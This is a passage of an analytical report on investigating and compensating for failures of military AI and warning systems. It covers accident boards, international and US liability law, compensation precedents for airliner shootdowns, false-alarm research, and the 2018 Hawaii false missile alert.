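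### Accident boards and shared reporting

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a US national safety board for algorithms, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates civil aviation accidents but does not regulate airlines, so it has less reason to excuse a bad regulation. It can compel evidence, and it lets manufacturers help gather facts while keeping them out of the analysis. That arrangement would suit an AI inquiry that needs the vendor's engineers.

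The closest American experiment was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2022 to study major computer security incidents. Its members came from government and industry, and in 2024 they published a blunt report on security failures at Microsoft. But the board couldn't compel evidence, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A board for military AI would need the power to compel evidence and legal protection against being closed during an inquiry.

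A single AI board might also know too little about the systems it investigated. Most of the *Gettysburg*'s problems involved radios, training and a ship's handover, so an AI specialist would have added little. It seems better to have a small permanent group of security-cleared AI investigators join the service board examining an accident, with the right to publish a dissent. The group could take over the whole inquiry when the command under investigation would otherwise appoint its own investigator, as happened after Minab.

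Shared reporting would capture near misses that no one investigates. Suppose ten commands use the same software, and each sees a particular fault about once every five years. Each command has about a 2 percent chance of seeing the fault at least twice in a year. If they pool their reports, the chance of at least two cases in a year is about 59 percent. It seems pooling could have exposed the fleet-wide identification fault, although the public accounts don't show what other ships had reported.

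Existing systems for reporting AI incidents are poorly suited to military malfunctions. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, draws largely on press reports, so it is unlikely to include a military near miss unless someone leaks it. California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but an ordinary false alarm at a military command would probably not qualify. A military scheme would have to accept classified reports, protect the people who file them, and send a short warning to every user of the same software within days, without waiting for the full inquiry.

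Findings can be published later even if some details must stay secret. In August 2026 Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) announced the findings on an Air Force drone that had crashed a year earlier in the Middle East command's area. It kept the exact location secret. Nobody was hurt in that crash. A false warning that nearly sends armed troops onto a foreign ship deserves at least as much explanation, even if no equipment is damaged.

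## Legal remedies for those harmed

An investigation can establish why a warning system failed, but it doesn't compensate anyone. Families who want money, or a judgment that someone acted wrongly, need a court with power over the defendant. They must then prove their case, which often depends on evidence that the defendant keeps secret.

Suppose an American air-defence unit is guarding a base in a friendly Gulf country during several weeks of missile and drone attacks. An airliner takes off from a nearby civil airport, and a machine-learning model labels it a cruise missile. The officer on watch has about a minute, believes the label and fires. All 150 people aboard die. They come from several countries, and one is an American soldier travelling under orders. The contractor had updated the model three weeks earlier.

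| Who claims | Against whom | What they must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victims' governments | United States | An unlawful use of force | Self-defence by honest mistake, and no court without consent |
| Civilians' families | United States, in its own courts | Negligence | Immunity for combat |
| The soldier's family | United States, in its own courts | Negligence | The *Feres* rule |
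| Any family | The contractor | A defect or carelessness that caused the deaths | The contractor defence and state secrets |
| Any family | The airline | A death in an accident on an international flight | A cap, unless the airline can't show it took care |
| A prosecutor | The officer or a commander | A guilty state of mind | Honest mistake |

### Claims between states

Under the rules of state responsibility, a state is responsible to other states for conduct that is attributable to it and breaks an international obligation. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001. Attribution would be easy here because armed forces act for the state and the model is part of their equipment. The United States could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. It would also be responsible for the officer's conduct, because a state answers for its soldiers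 even when they exceed their orders.

Breach is harder to establish. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight but preserves their right of self-defence. The officer thought the base was under attack, but the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which on a strict reading means a real attack. However, after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, the United States suggested that a mistake of fact might not make a state liable, and Britain, France, Japan and others seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively defended a narrow excuse for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes by forces that must react on the spot. No international court has settled the question.

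If that excuse exists, a claim over an AI error will depend largely on what the state did before anyone fired. Even if the officer's belief was reasonable given what was on the screen, the state chose the software. To show that it acted reasonably, the state would need evidence that it used good training data, tested the system realistically and protected it against tampering. There is a good case for requiring more of a system that can prompt a use of force, including very high measured reliability, attempts by friendly hackers to fool it, and trials against other countries' automated systems. The state that fired should have to prove all this, since it holds the records.

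Under a reasonableness test, judges would probably compare a state with its peers. If most armies test their models badly, bad testing could pass as reasonable. The test also leaves 150 families with nothing if the state was careful but unlucky, although the 2001 rules leave open whether a state with a valid excuse must still pay for the loss.

The United States might also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control. This defence fails if a state took on the risk, and the United States arguably did so by using a model it knew would sometimes be wrong. The plea is more plausible if an enemy had secretly corrupted the training data, but the victims' governments would then ask why the enemy had been able to do so.

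The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case, however strong, only if both states have consented, usually through a treaty. Families cannot bring a case themselves, so their governments decide whether to sue and when to settle.

### Iran Air 655 and the 1996 settlement

The *Vincennes* had the Aegis combat system but no learned model. Its crew had entered Iranian waters and was fighting Iranian gunboats when it mistook a climbing Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. President Reagan told Congress the next day that the ship had fired in self-defence. According to Tashima's (1989) ruling in *Nejad v. United States*, one of the families' lawsuits, the United States kept to that position even after offering the families money.

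Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on the merits, so the case set no precedent on mistaken self-defence. In the settlement, the United States expressed regret for the deaths and agreed to pay $131.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

Of the $131.8 million settlement, $61.8 million was for the heirs of those killed in the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. The other $70 million was part of a wider deal on unrelated claims, and an award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) shows that the total included money already in bank accounts. The heirs' share comes to about $213,000 for each of the 290 people killed. The average per Iranian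 victim was somewhat higher, because the money was only for their heirs.

Washington said that none of its money under the deal would go to the Iranian government. But The Independent's *Iran compensated for downing of plane* reported that Tehran had announced a payment to Iran and said $30 million of it was for the lost aircraft. If Tehran was right, the $30 million must have come out of the other $70 million.

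### Flight 752 and the Azerbaijani airliner

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked American positions in Iraq that night and expected retaliation. It admitted the shootdown after three days of denials. It later said the launcher's radar had been misaligned and its operator had fired without permission, and nobody has suggested that AI was involved.

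The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called the explanation plausible but noted that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Canadian government analysts with access to classified intelligence worked out that an error of 105 degrees would have made an airliner coming from the airport, to the southeast, seem to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. According to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the operator probably left the error uncorrected for six hours.

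The analysts did not think this should have been enough to destroy an airliner. Iran had put missile units on high alert beside an international airport, kept the airspace open and warned no airline. In the imagined case, a victim's government could make the same complaint about a base next to a civil airport without proving anything about the model.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain declared talks with Iran futile in January 2022 and have since brought two cases. Families track both cases in PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*. As of August 2026, neither had produced a ruling on whether Iran broke the law.

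| | Montreal Convention of 1971 | Chicago Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Where | ICJ | Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency |
| Started | July 2023 | January 2024 |
| Allegation | Iran failed to prevent and punish an offence against aviation, or to investigate it fairly | Iran used weapons against a civil aircraft |
| Iran's response | Objected in January 2025 that the court has no jurisdiction | Lost the same objection in March 2025 and appealed to the ICJ in April |
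| Position in August 2026 | Merits suspended | Paused during the appeal, in which the four states replied in March 2026 |

The ICAO Council had decided only that it could hear the case against Iran, although the Kyiv Independent's *Iran files UN court case against Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and UK* described the decision as holding Iran responsible. For an honest mistake, the Chicago Convention looks like the better route because its Article 3 *bis* does not mention intent. The offences in the 1971 treaty are intentional acts, and Iran can argue that an operator who misread a radar did not commit one. In May 2025 the ICAO Council found that Russia had broken its obligations when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, so a claim of this kind can succeed, at least against a state that denies firing at all.

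Azerbaijan got a result much faster by negotiating. On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences on alert for Ukrainian drones damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet near Grozny. It crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Russia first suggested a bird strike. President Ilham Aliyev demanded an apology, an admission of guilt, punishment and compensation, and by July 2025 Azerbaijan was threatening international arbitration (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025, *Baku to seek international arbitration against Moscow over fatal plane crash*). President Putin acknowledged the role of Russian air defences in October 2025, and in April 2026 the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation (Aliyeva, 2026, *Russia agrees to pay compensation to Azerbaijan over 2024 airliner tragedy*).

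Russia and Azerbaijan's joint statement called the strike on the jet unintentional and did not explain how they had settled the payments, according to Meduza's *Russia and Azerbaijan say they have settled all issues* (2026). Kazakhstan had not finished its investigation. The victims' families will probably get money, but there is no public finding on who gave the order or why the unit mistook the jet for a drone, and no punishment has been announced.

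### Suing the American government

Nobody can sue the US government unless Congress has consented. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress allowed many claims for negligence but kept immunity for combatant activities in time of war. It also excluded claims that arise in a foreign country, which alone would bar claims by the families of the imagined airliner's passengers.

The relatives of people who died on Iran Air 655 lost their claims because of the combat exception. In *Nejad*, Judge Tashima reasoned that courts had no standards for judging care in battle and should not review the president's military decisions. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court disagreed on that point. Judge Reinhardt wrote that courts can decide claims for money even when they concern military operations, including claims by enemy civilians. But he still found the government immune. He held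 that a "time of war" did not require a declaration, and that an organised series of significant hostile encounters was enough. The immunity applied even if the crew had been careless or had known the plane was civilian, as long as it fired to further military aims or defend lives or property.

Reinhardt gave three reasons for the exception. Congress did not want troops to hesitate in combat for fear of lawsuits, it would make little sense to compensate a few of war's many innocent victims, and few Americans would want to punish their own servicemen for defending themselves. The worry about hesitation is persuasive for an officer with a minute to decide, but much less so for a general who accepted an untested update three weeks earlier.

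The exception would not apply to an accident in peacetime. If a unit guarding Washington shot down an airliner by mistake, the victims' families could sue for negligence, but the government would be immune for policy choices that the law leaves to officials. That immunity probably covers the choice of alarm threshold, but it does not cover ignoring a mandatory order to check a second radar, so a clear written procedure would help the families a great deal.

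The soldier's family also faces the rule in *Feres v. United States* (1950), which bars members of the armed forces from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service, in war or peace. Defenders of the rule usually argue that service members have other benefits. A soldier's family receives a death payment of $100,000 and usually life insurance, without having to prove that anyone was at fault. These benefits are more certain than a lawsuit, but they give the Army no particular reason to find out what the model did.

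### Suing the contractor

A company has no sovereign immunity, so families often sue the manufacturer. In *Nejad*, families sued 12 contractors, including RCA, which had built Aegis. The court dismissed the claims before anyone had to produce evidence about the design.

Contractors' main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, as the government had specified. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is protected from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

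A learned model fits this test poorly. The government might specify that the model must recognise 99 percent of cruise missiles, but nobody specifies the internal numbers that made it mistake this airliner for one. *Boyle* gives the example of an air conditioner for which the government sets only the cooling capacity. The maker can meet that requirement and also include a safety feature that state law demands, so an injured person can normally sue. A model bought to meet a performance target looks more like the air conditioner than the hatch.

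A contractor has a stronger defense if a general has reviewed the training data, read the list of known faults and signed off on the error rate. Good records of who accepted which risk therefore help the contractor escape liability, and the government that accepted the risk is immune. The contractor's duty to warn covers only the dangers it knows about, so a company that tests less has less to disclose.

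The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* explains that lower courts have also had to work out whether *Boyle* covers manufacturing defects at all. If the contractor's staff had mislabelled a batch of training images against their own instructions, the families could argue that the model had a manufacturing defect rather than a design defect.

*Koohi* gave contractors much broader protection from liability. Judge Reinhardt held that neither the government nor the makers of Aegis owed a duty of care to people against whom the Navy directed force. This seems harsh on airline passengers, whom nobody meant to attack, and it also protects decisions that engineers made in peacetime, years earlier.

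On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court cast doubt on legal shields this broad in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed on an American base in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, one of the wounded, sued Fluor, the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber. Lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that it could proceed, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. The majority reasoned that, even in a war zone, federal interests could displace a claim only if the conduct was in effect the military's own.

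The three dissenters feared that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army, and that lawyers would then question commanders about wartime decisions. Their concern is reasonable, since a contractor sued over a faulty model would also blame the military.

*Hencely* would help the imagined families most if the contractor had broken its instructions, for instance by changing the model without permission or skipping a test that the contract required, and least if the Army had approved the feature that failed. Its effect on *Koohi* is uncertain, because Fluor's case concerned supervision on a base rather than the design of a weapon, and an American soldier rather than people hit by a missile. The ruling lets Hencely's suit continue, but he has not yet won any damages. Congress could still restore the broader protection by statute, one of several options in the Congressional Research Service's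 *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

### When the evidence is secret

A claim that gets past all these defences can still fail if the government invokes the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court. The widow of Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot killed by a Patriot crew in April 2003, sued the Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, alleging that it had known the system often mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. The secretary of the Army then claimed the privilege over the Patriot's identification software and the battery's rules for firing.

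Raytheon wanted to argue that the Army had known about the Patriot's limits and accepted them, and that its crew had broken procedure. It also pointed out that a radar plane had been correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. Stearns (2008), in *White v. Raytheon Company*, accepted that the family could have made a basic case from public information. But he saw no practical way for Raytheon to defend itself without using secret information, so he dismissed the claim before a jury could decide whether the company or the Army was more to blame.

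In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed a suit by families of Marines killed by an American missile in the Gulf War. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and the judge also held that the contractor's immunity barred the claim.

Hencely had an advantage over White's widow because the Army had investigated the bombing, named Fluor's poor supervision as the main cause, and let the report become evidence. Families of the imagined passengers would therefore depend heavily on whether the military chose to publish its findings. A fairer system might let lawyers with security clearances argue over the logs before a judge in private. Britain has allowed something similar in civil cases since 2013, though the claimant can't see the secret evidence and so can't help answer it.

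### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

If a European army had bought the model from a European company, the EU's new Product Liability Directive could apply. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. Injured people and the families of the dead have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The judge can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

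Several of these rules suit a learned model well. A company remains liable for defects that come from its own updates, and a mistake by someone else, such as the officer, doesn't reduce what it owes the victims. An old model that receives a substantial update after the date may count as a new product.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the directive has no general exemption for military products, but it makes companies liable, not the state that fired. It probably doesn't cover software that an army writes for itself, because nobody supplies that software commercially. The EU treaties let governments withhold information essential to their security, and it is unclear whether a judge could presume that a company's product was defective if its government had forbidden the company to disclose information about it. If the crash happened outside Europe, the judge might also have to apply another country's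 law.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have given people suing over someone's carelessness with AI access to evidence, and let judges presume that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The families of the imagined passengers lost little, because the proposal's rules on access to evidence applied only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and that Act excludes military systems.

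Suing a European government over its army's actions may be no easier than suing the US government. In 2009, a German officer called in an air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan that killed many civilians. In a case over the strike, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the ordinary law on officials' negligence did not apply to military operations abroad.

### Suing at home, or suing the airline

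Families might prefer to sue a foreign government in their own country's courts. States are normally immune there from lawsuits over what their armed forces do, but Canada has removed immunity from governments it lists as supporters of terrorism. Relatives of six people who died on flight 752 sued Iran under this exception, and in January 2022 an Ontario judge awarded them C$107 million.

To win, the plaintiffs had to prove that the attack was terrorism, and in May 2021 the court found that it had been intentional. Iran did not take part, so no one contested this. A month later, the Canadian government's own analysts concluded that the operator had probably misidentified the plane. A genuine AI error would not fit the terrorism exception, and plaintiffs who win may still not be paid. Iran responded by suing Canada at the ICJ for violating Iran's immunity, according to TRENDS MENA.

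Iran allows similar suits against the United States. In 2026 a Tehran court heard one brought by families of those killed in the Minab school strike. An expert witness told the judge that using AI could not relieve people of the duty to verify a target, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. The United States did not appear and is very unlikely to pay.

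The airline is the easiest defendant to sue, although it had the least to do with the error. Under a 1999 treaty, an airline must pay proven losses of up to about $200,000 for each passenger who dies in an accident on an international flight, whether or not it was at fault. It must also pay any proven losses above that amount unless it can show that it was not negligent or that someone else alone caused the loss. In 2024 an Ontario judge held Ukraine International Airlines fully liable because it had not shown that it took enough care in deciding to fly from Tehran that morning. This liability helps the families and gives airlines a reason to avoid war zones, but it puts no pressure on whoever operates the missiles.

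### Criminal and command responsibility

The officer who fired would probably not be guilty of a war crime. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and someone who honestly believes that an airliner is a missile does not intend to kill civilians. The families of flight 752 asked the court's prosecutor to examine their case in September 2022, but the prosecutor has not publicly announced an investigation.

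Commanders can be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not stop or punish them. This doctrine doesn't help much with a faulty model, because the officer has committed no crime and software can't commit one. The closest case would be a general who kept the model running after reading that it confused climbing airliners with missiles. Even that decision looks more like recklessness than intent, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough.

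Under national law, a court-martial could try the officer or the general for dereliction of duty or negligent killing. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over flight MH17. It held that it would make no difference if they had meant to hit a military aircraft, because they had no right to take part in the fighting and any shootdown was therefore a crime. Regular soldiers defending a base do have that right, so mistaking a civilian aircraft for a military one would matter in their case.

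Governments may also use criminal trials to protect senior people. In April 2023, an Iranian military court convicted ten people over the downing of flight 752. The families called the trial a sham that left out senior officials, and Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had already warned against letting the leadership hide behind "low-ranking scapegoats". In the imagined case, the officer on watch would be the obvious scapegoat.

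### Payments without a legal duty

Since lawsuits so rarely succeed, most families who receive anything get it through a voluntary or negotiated payment, usually without an admission of fault.

| Event | Deaths | Who paid or offered | Amount per death | Time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the frigate *Stark*, 1987 | 37 | Iraq | About $738,000 | About 2 years |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | United States | About $213,000 | Over 7 years |
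| Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001 | 78 | Ukraine | $200,000 | About 2 years |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 176 | Iran | $150,000 offered | None |
| Azerbaijan Airlines, 2024 | 38 | Russia | Not published | 16 months |

None of these cases is known to have involved a learned model. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq to Pay $27.1 Million to 37 Stark Victims’ Kin* reports the tentative agreement behind the *Stark* figure, though its text gives the total as $27.3 million. Iraq had made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of about 92 percent of what Washington wanted. Under the agreement, an American sailor's family was due more than three times the average for Iran Air 655, although both attacks were apparently mistakes. Differences in earnings may explain some of the gap, and bargaining power probably explains much of the rest.

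Poorer victims of ground wars get far less. Germany paid $5,000 to each family after the Kunduz airstrike. In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments for civilian harm. At the rate paid for the Iran Air victims, that would cover 14 deaths a year.

A government can make such payments within weeks, without waiting for investigators or revealing how its radar works. But the payments do little to hold it accountable, because it can pay specifically to avoid explaining what happened.

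### War torts and no-fault compensation

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, even if no person intended them. She later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts in war. A tort is a civil wrong that calls for compensation, and Crootof wants this liability to exist alongside criminal law, so that a state can owe money for a death even when no one committed a crime. Diego Mauri also discusses state liability in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, in a chapter titled *'Killer Pays'*.

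This would remove the worst difficulties in the imagined airliner case. The families would have to show only that an American missile hit the plane and what they had lost. Nobody would need to inspect the model, decide whether the officer acted reasonably or reveal the threshold.

States have already accepted strict liability in a similar area, damage from falling satellites. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite is absolutely liable if it falls and damages property on the ground or an aircraft in flight. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million in 1981 after a nuclear-powered military satellite scattered debris over the Northwest Territories. If an American satellite fell on the imagined airliner, the United States would owe compensation regardless of fault.

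The most obvious objection is that states won't agree. They accepted the satellite rule when accidents seemed rare and any country might be the victim, but a state with a strong army expects to pay most of the compensation in a war. Compensating for every civilian death in a large war could also be enormously expensive, and fraud would be hard to detect in places with few records.

A scheme limited to civil airliners avoids most of this. Passenger lists make the victims easy to identify, and the cost is manageable. The shootdowns of Iran Air 655, MH17, flight 752 and the Azerbaijani jet killed 802 people over about 38 years. Compensation of $1 million per death would have averaged around $21 million a year, less than the price of many single military aircraft. Including other shootdowns would raise the cost, but not enough to make it unmanageable.

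Critics also worry that a fixed price would make killing civilians seem acceptable, or that payments from the treasury would not change how officers behave. The second concern is stronger because the command that bought the model would hardly notice a payment from the general budget. Charging the command's own budget would give its general a reason to care, but also a reason to dispute that the command's missile caused the harm.

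A rule that makes states pay without proof of fault should cover any mistaken shootdown, whether or not a learned model was involved. If it covered only cases involving such a model, a state could save money by using a worse system without one, or by denying that the model had influenced the officer. No-fault payment also removes the trial at which lawyers might have forced disclosure of the facts, so any scheme would need a separate duty to investigate and publish the cause.

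### Near misses

If the officer had waited ten more seconds and recognised the airliner, nobody could bring any of these claims, because no passengers would have died and there would be no damages to recover. The contractor would still have delivered the faulty update, and the general would still have accepted it with the same test missing, but usually nobody outside the command would know.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980, among the most serious malfunctions on record, left no injured person with a claim. Nor did the false report about the Chinese ship, since the Americans never boarded it. If they had, China could have complained of an unlawful boarding and injured sailors might have had a claim, even though the analyst's error would have been the same. If a false alarm started a nuclear war, there might be no working court to hear claims.

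Liability gives contractors only a weak incentive to reduce errors when errors are common but disasters are rare. If crews catch 49 out of every 50 false labels, the contractor faces a lawsuit over at most one error in 50 and can present the other 49 as proof that the safeguards work.

The buyer can fill some of this gap by contract, since it doesn't need an injured person to enforce one. It could require the contractor to fix the cause of every near miss at its own expense, and hold back part of the price until the contractor does. It would be better to penalise concealment than to fine each near miss, because such fines would give both the contractor and the crew a reason not to record any. An office outside the squadron that holds its own copy of the logs would have a fair chance of detecting concealment.

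## What the public is told, and what that does to trust

Most malfunctions never reach a court, so the public usually learns about them only from leaks or from what the operator chooses to disclose. An operator's explanation can change how much people trust a warning system, but whether the system deserves that trust depends on its record, its safeguards and the people who run it.

Public trust in a warning system can fall even as the system improves. Before Hawaii's false missile alert on 13 January 2018, one person could send a false warning to the whole state, and hardly any residents knew it. A month later, residents probably trusted the system much less, although it deserved slightly more trust because the state had begun to fix it.

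People can also act sensibly on a warning they don't completely trust. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. By the threshold rule, sheltering is still justified at odds of one to three if being caught by a tornado is more than three times as bad as wasting half an hour in the basement. The odds for any single house are much lower, but for most people being caught would be vastly worse than wasting the half hour.

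### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and records how each turned out. Researchers measure false alarms with the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. The earlier worked examples used a different rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm.

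Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to allow for other differences between them. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. They did not observe whether anyone took shelter, so a regional difference missing from the regression could explain part of the result.

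For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, and completed 804 interviews about what people had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to act. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent.

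The people interviewed had little idea how often warnings were false. Nearly 65 percent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most of these areas. Their beliefs about false alarms did not predict whether they acted. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who hadn't noticed them, and Trainor and colleagues admit that part of the causal explanation is missing.

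Their result is also more fragile than one might expect from 804 interviews. Everyone in a county has the same false-alarm ratio, so the study effectively compares 17 places, which may differ in many other ways. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part.

Other researchers have found that false alarms have little or no effect on how people respond to warnings. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found none. Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. For tornado warnings, the effect is probably real but modest, and nobody has shown convincingly how it works.

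If false alarms lead people to ignore later, true warnings, then F, the harm from a false alarm in the threshold rule, must include the harm to those people. Simmons and Sutter estimated that extra false alarms cause about as many casualties as better detection prevents. If so, moving the threshold in either direction would not reduce casualties, and only a system that is better at telling tornadoes from other storms would help.

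The reason for a false alarm may matter as much as the number of false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 percent described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them thought forecasters were lying. The Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning was false, or why, so people have to guess which kind they received. In a workshop described in *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*, one participant recalled Japanese colleagues arguing that officials should send alerts even if they "swing and miss". People who share this view will forgive a warning about a storm that fades, but they may not forgive a drill sent out by mistake.

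### Sirens in wartime

Research on missile alerts suggests that people can stop responding even when the alerts are good. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track movement after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. At first people moved quickly. This response may have prevented as many as 45 percent of casualties in the first few months, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023).

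The response then weakened, which Polyak told USAGM, the American government's international broadcaster, might have raised civilian casualties by 10 to 15 percent. People seemed to be tired of living in an emergency. The researchers concluded that they were not simply learning which alerts to ignore, because changes in the alerts' accuracy did not explain the decline. The casualty figures are rougher than the movement data, since phone locations show that people moved but not that moving saved lives.

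Israeli officials have tried to protect their warning system's credibility by warning fewer people at a time. In The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*, an official says the military began one phase of attacks with broad warning areas and later narrowed them. People's responses still varied widely. Some left shelters early or kept driving, though a nearby hit made them more careful.

People sometimes fail to shelter for reasons other than distrust. The Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute (2026), an Israeli research centre, surveyed people about why they did not always enter a protected space. Their reasons included thinking they were unlikely to be hit, but also tiredness, crowding, fear of falling on the way and shelters they couldn't physically enter. *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* suggests that the Iron Dome interceptors may also have reassured people enough for them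 to ignore instructions, and notes that some civilians were killed or injured in earlier Gaza conflicts after doing so. More accurate alerts would not fix most of these problems.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The alert was false, and it did not involve AI.

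The agency was running a drill at a change of shift. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), Senate testimony by an official of the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, describes what went wrong. The night supervisor told the day supervisor about the drill only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought the night shift would run it and was not in the room. The recording that started the drill included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the script of a real alert, which said it was not a drill. One warning officer believed it was real and sent the alert.

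Nobody else on duty made that mistake, so requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the alert. The state's own review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), found that only some shifts required two people and that the software could not enforce that requirement. Honolulu Civil Beat (2018) reported that the agency had also run six missile drills in the previous eight days. Other agencies told the FCC that they would not tolerate an unsupervised drill.

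US Pacific Command quickly confirmed that there was no threat, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Yet the state took 13 minutes to post a correction on social media and 38 minutes to send one through the channels that had carried the alert. Hara blames the delay mainly on the lack of a prepared way to withdraw an alert. Staff had to create a new event code during the incident. Their checklist did not include calling the agency's press officer. Overloaded mobile networks kept officials from reaching each other, and the agency's website crashed after more than 40,000 hits in three minutes.

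The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. It recommended two-person approval, separate software for tests, and a rule that corrections go out over the same systems as the false alert.

In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) sorted 14,530 tweets by theme. During the 38 minutes before the correction, people tried to find out whether the threat was real, passed it on and expressed fear. Mistrust of the authorities appeared as a theme only in the 38 minutes after the correction, along with anger at how long it had taken. The researchers did not report how many tweets expressed mistrust, so the study does not show how common it was.

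The psychologists Jones and Silver followed almost 15,000 Twitter users for six weeks before the alert and three weeks after it, according to the British Psychological Society. The users' choice of words suggested that their anxiety stayed high for days, especially among those who had seemed calmest before. The result for the calmest users could be partly a statistical artefact, because people selected for unusually calm tweets tend to look more anxious later whatever happens. But UC Irvine (2019), where the two did the research, also reported that fear lingered after officials said there was no danger.

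Hara wrote that the event had "severely degraded" public trust, but gave no survey evidence. The review made 44 recommendations and, unusually, published the progress on each. By 18 February the agency had added the call to the press officer and suspended its missile drills. Two-person activation was half finished. Work had not started on a separate computer for drills, which NORAD had also lacked in 1979. Hara also wrote that the agency was ready for natural and man-made disasters except a nuclear missile attack. That was unlikely to reassure residents, but they could use it to judge how far to trust the agency's missile planning.

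### A bag of Doritos in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's AI system flagged a bag of Doritos as a possible gun. Police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School near Baltimore, then handcuffed him, searched him and found the empty bag.

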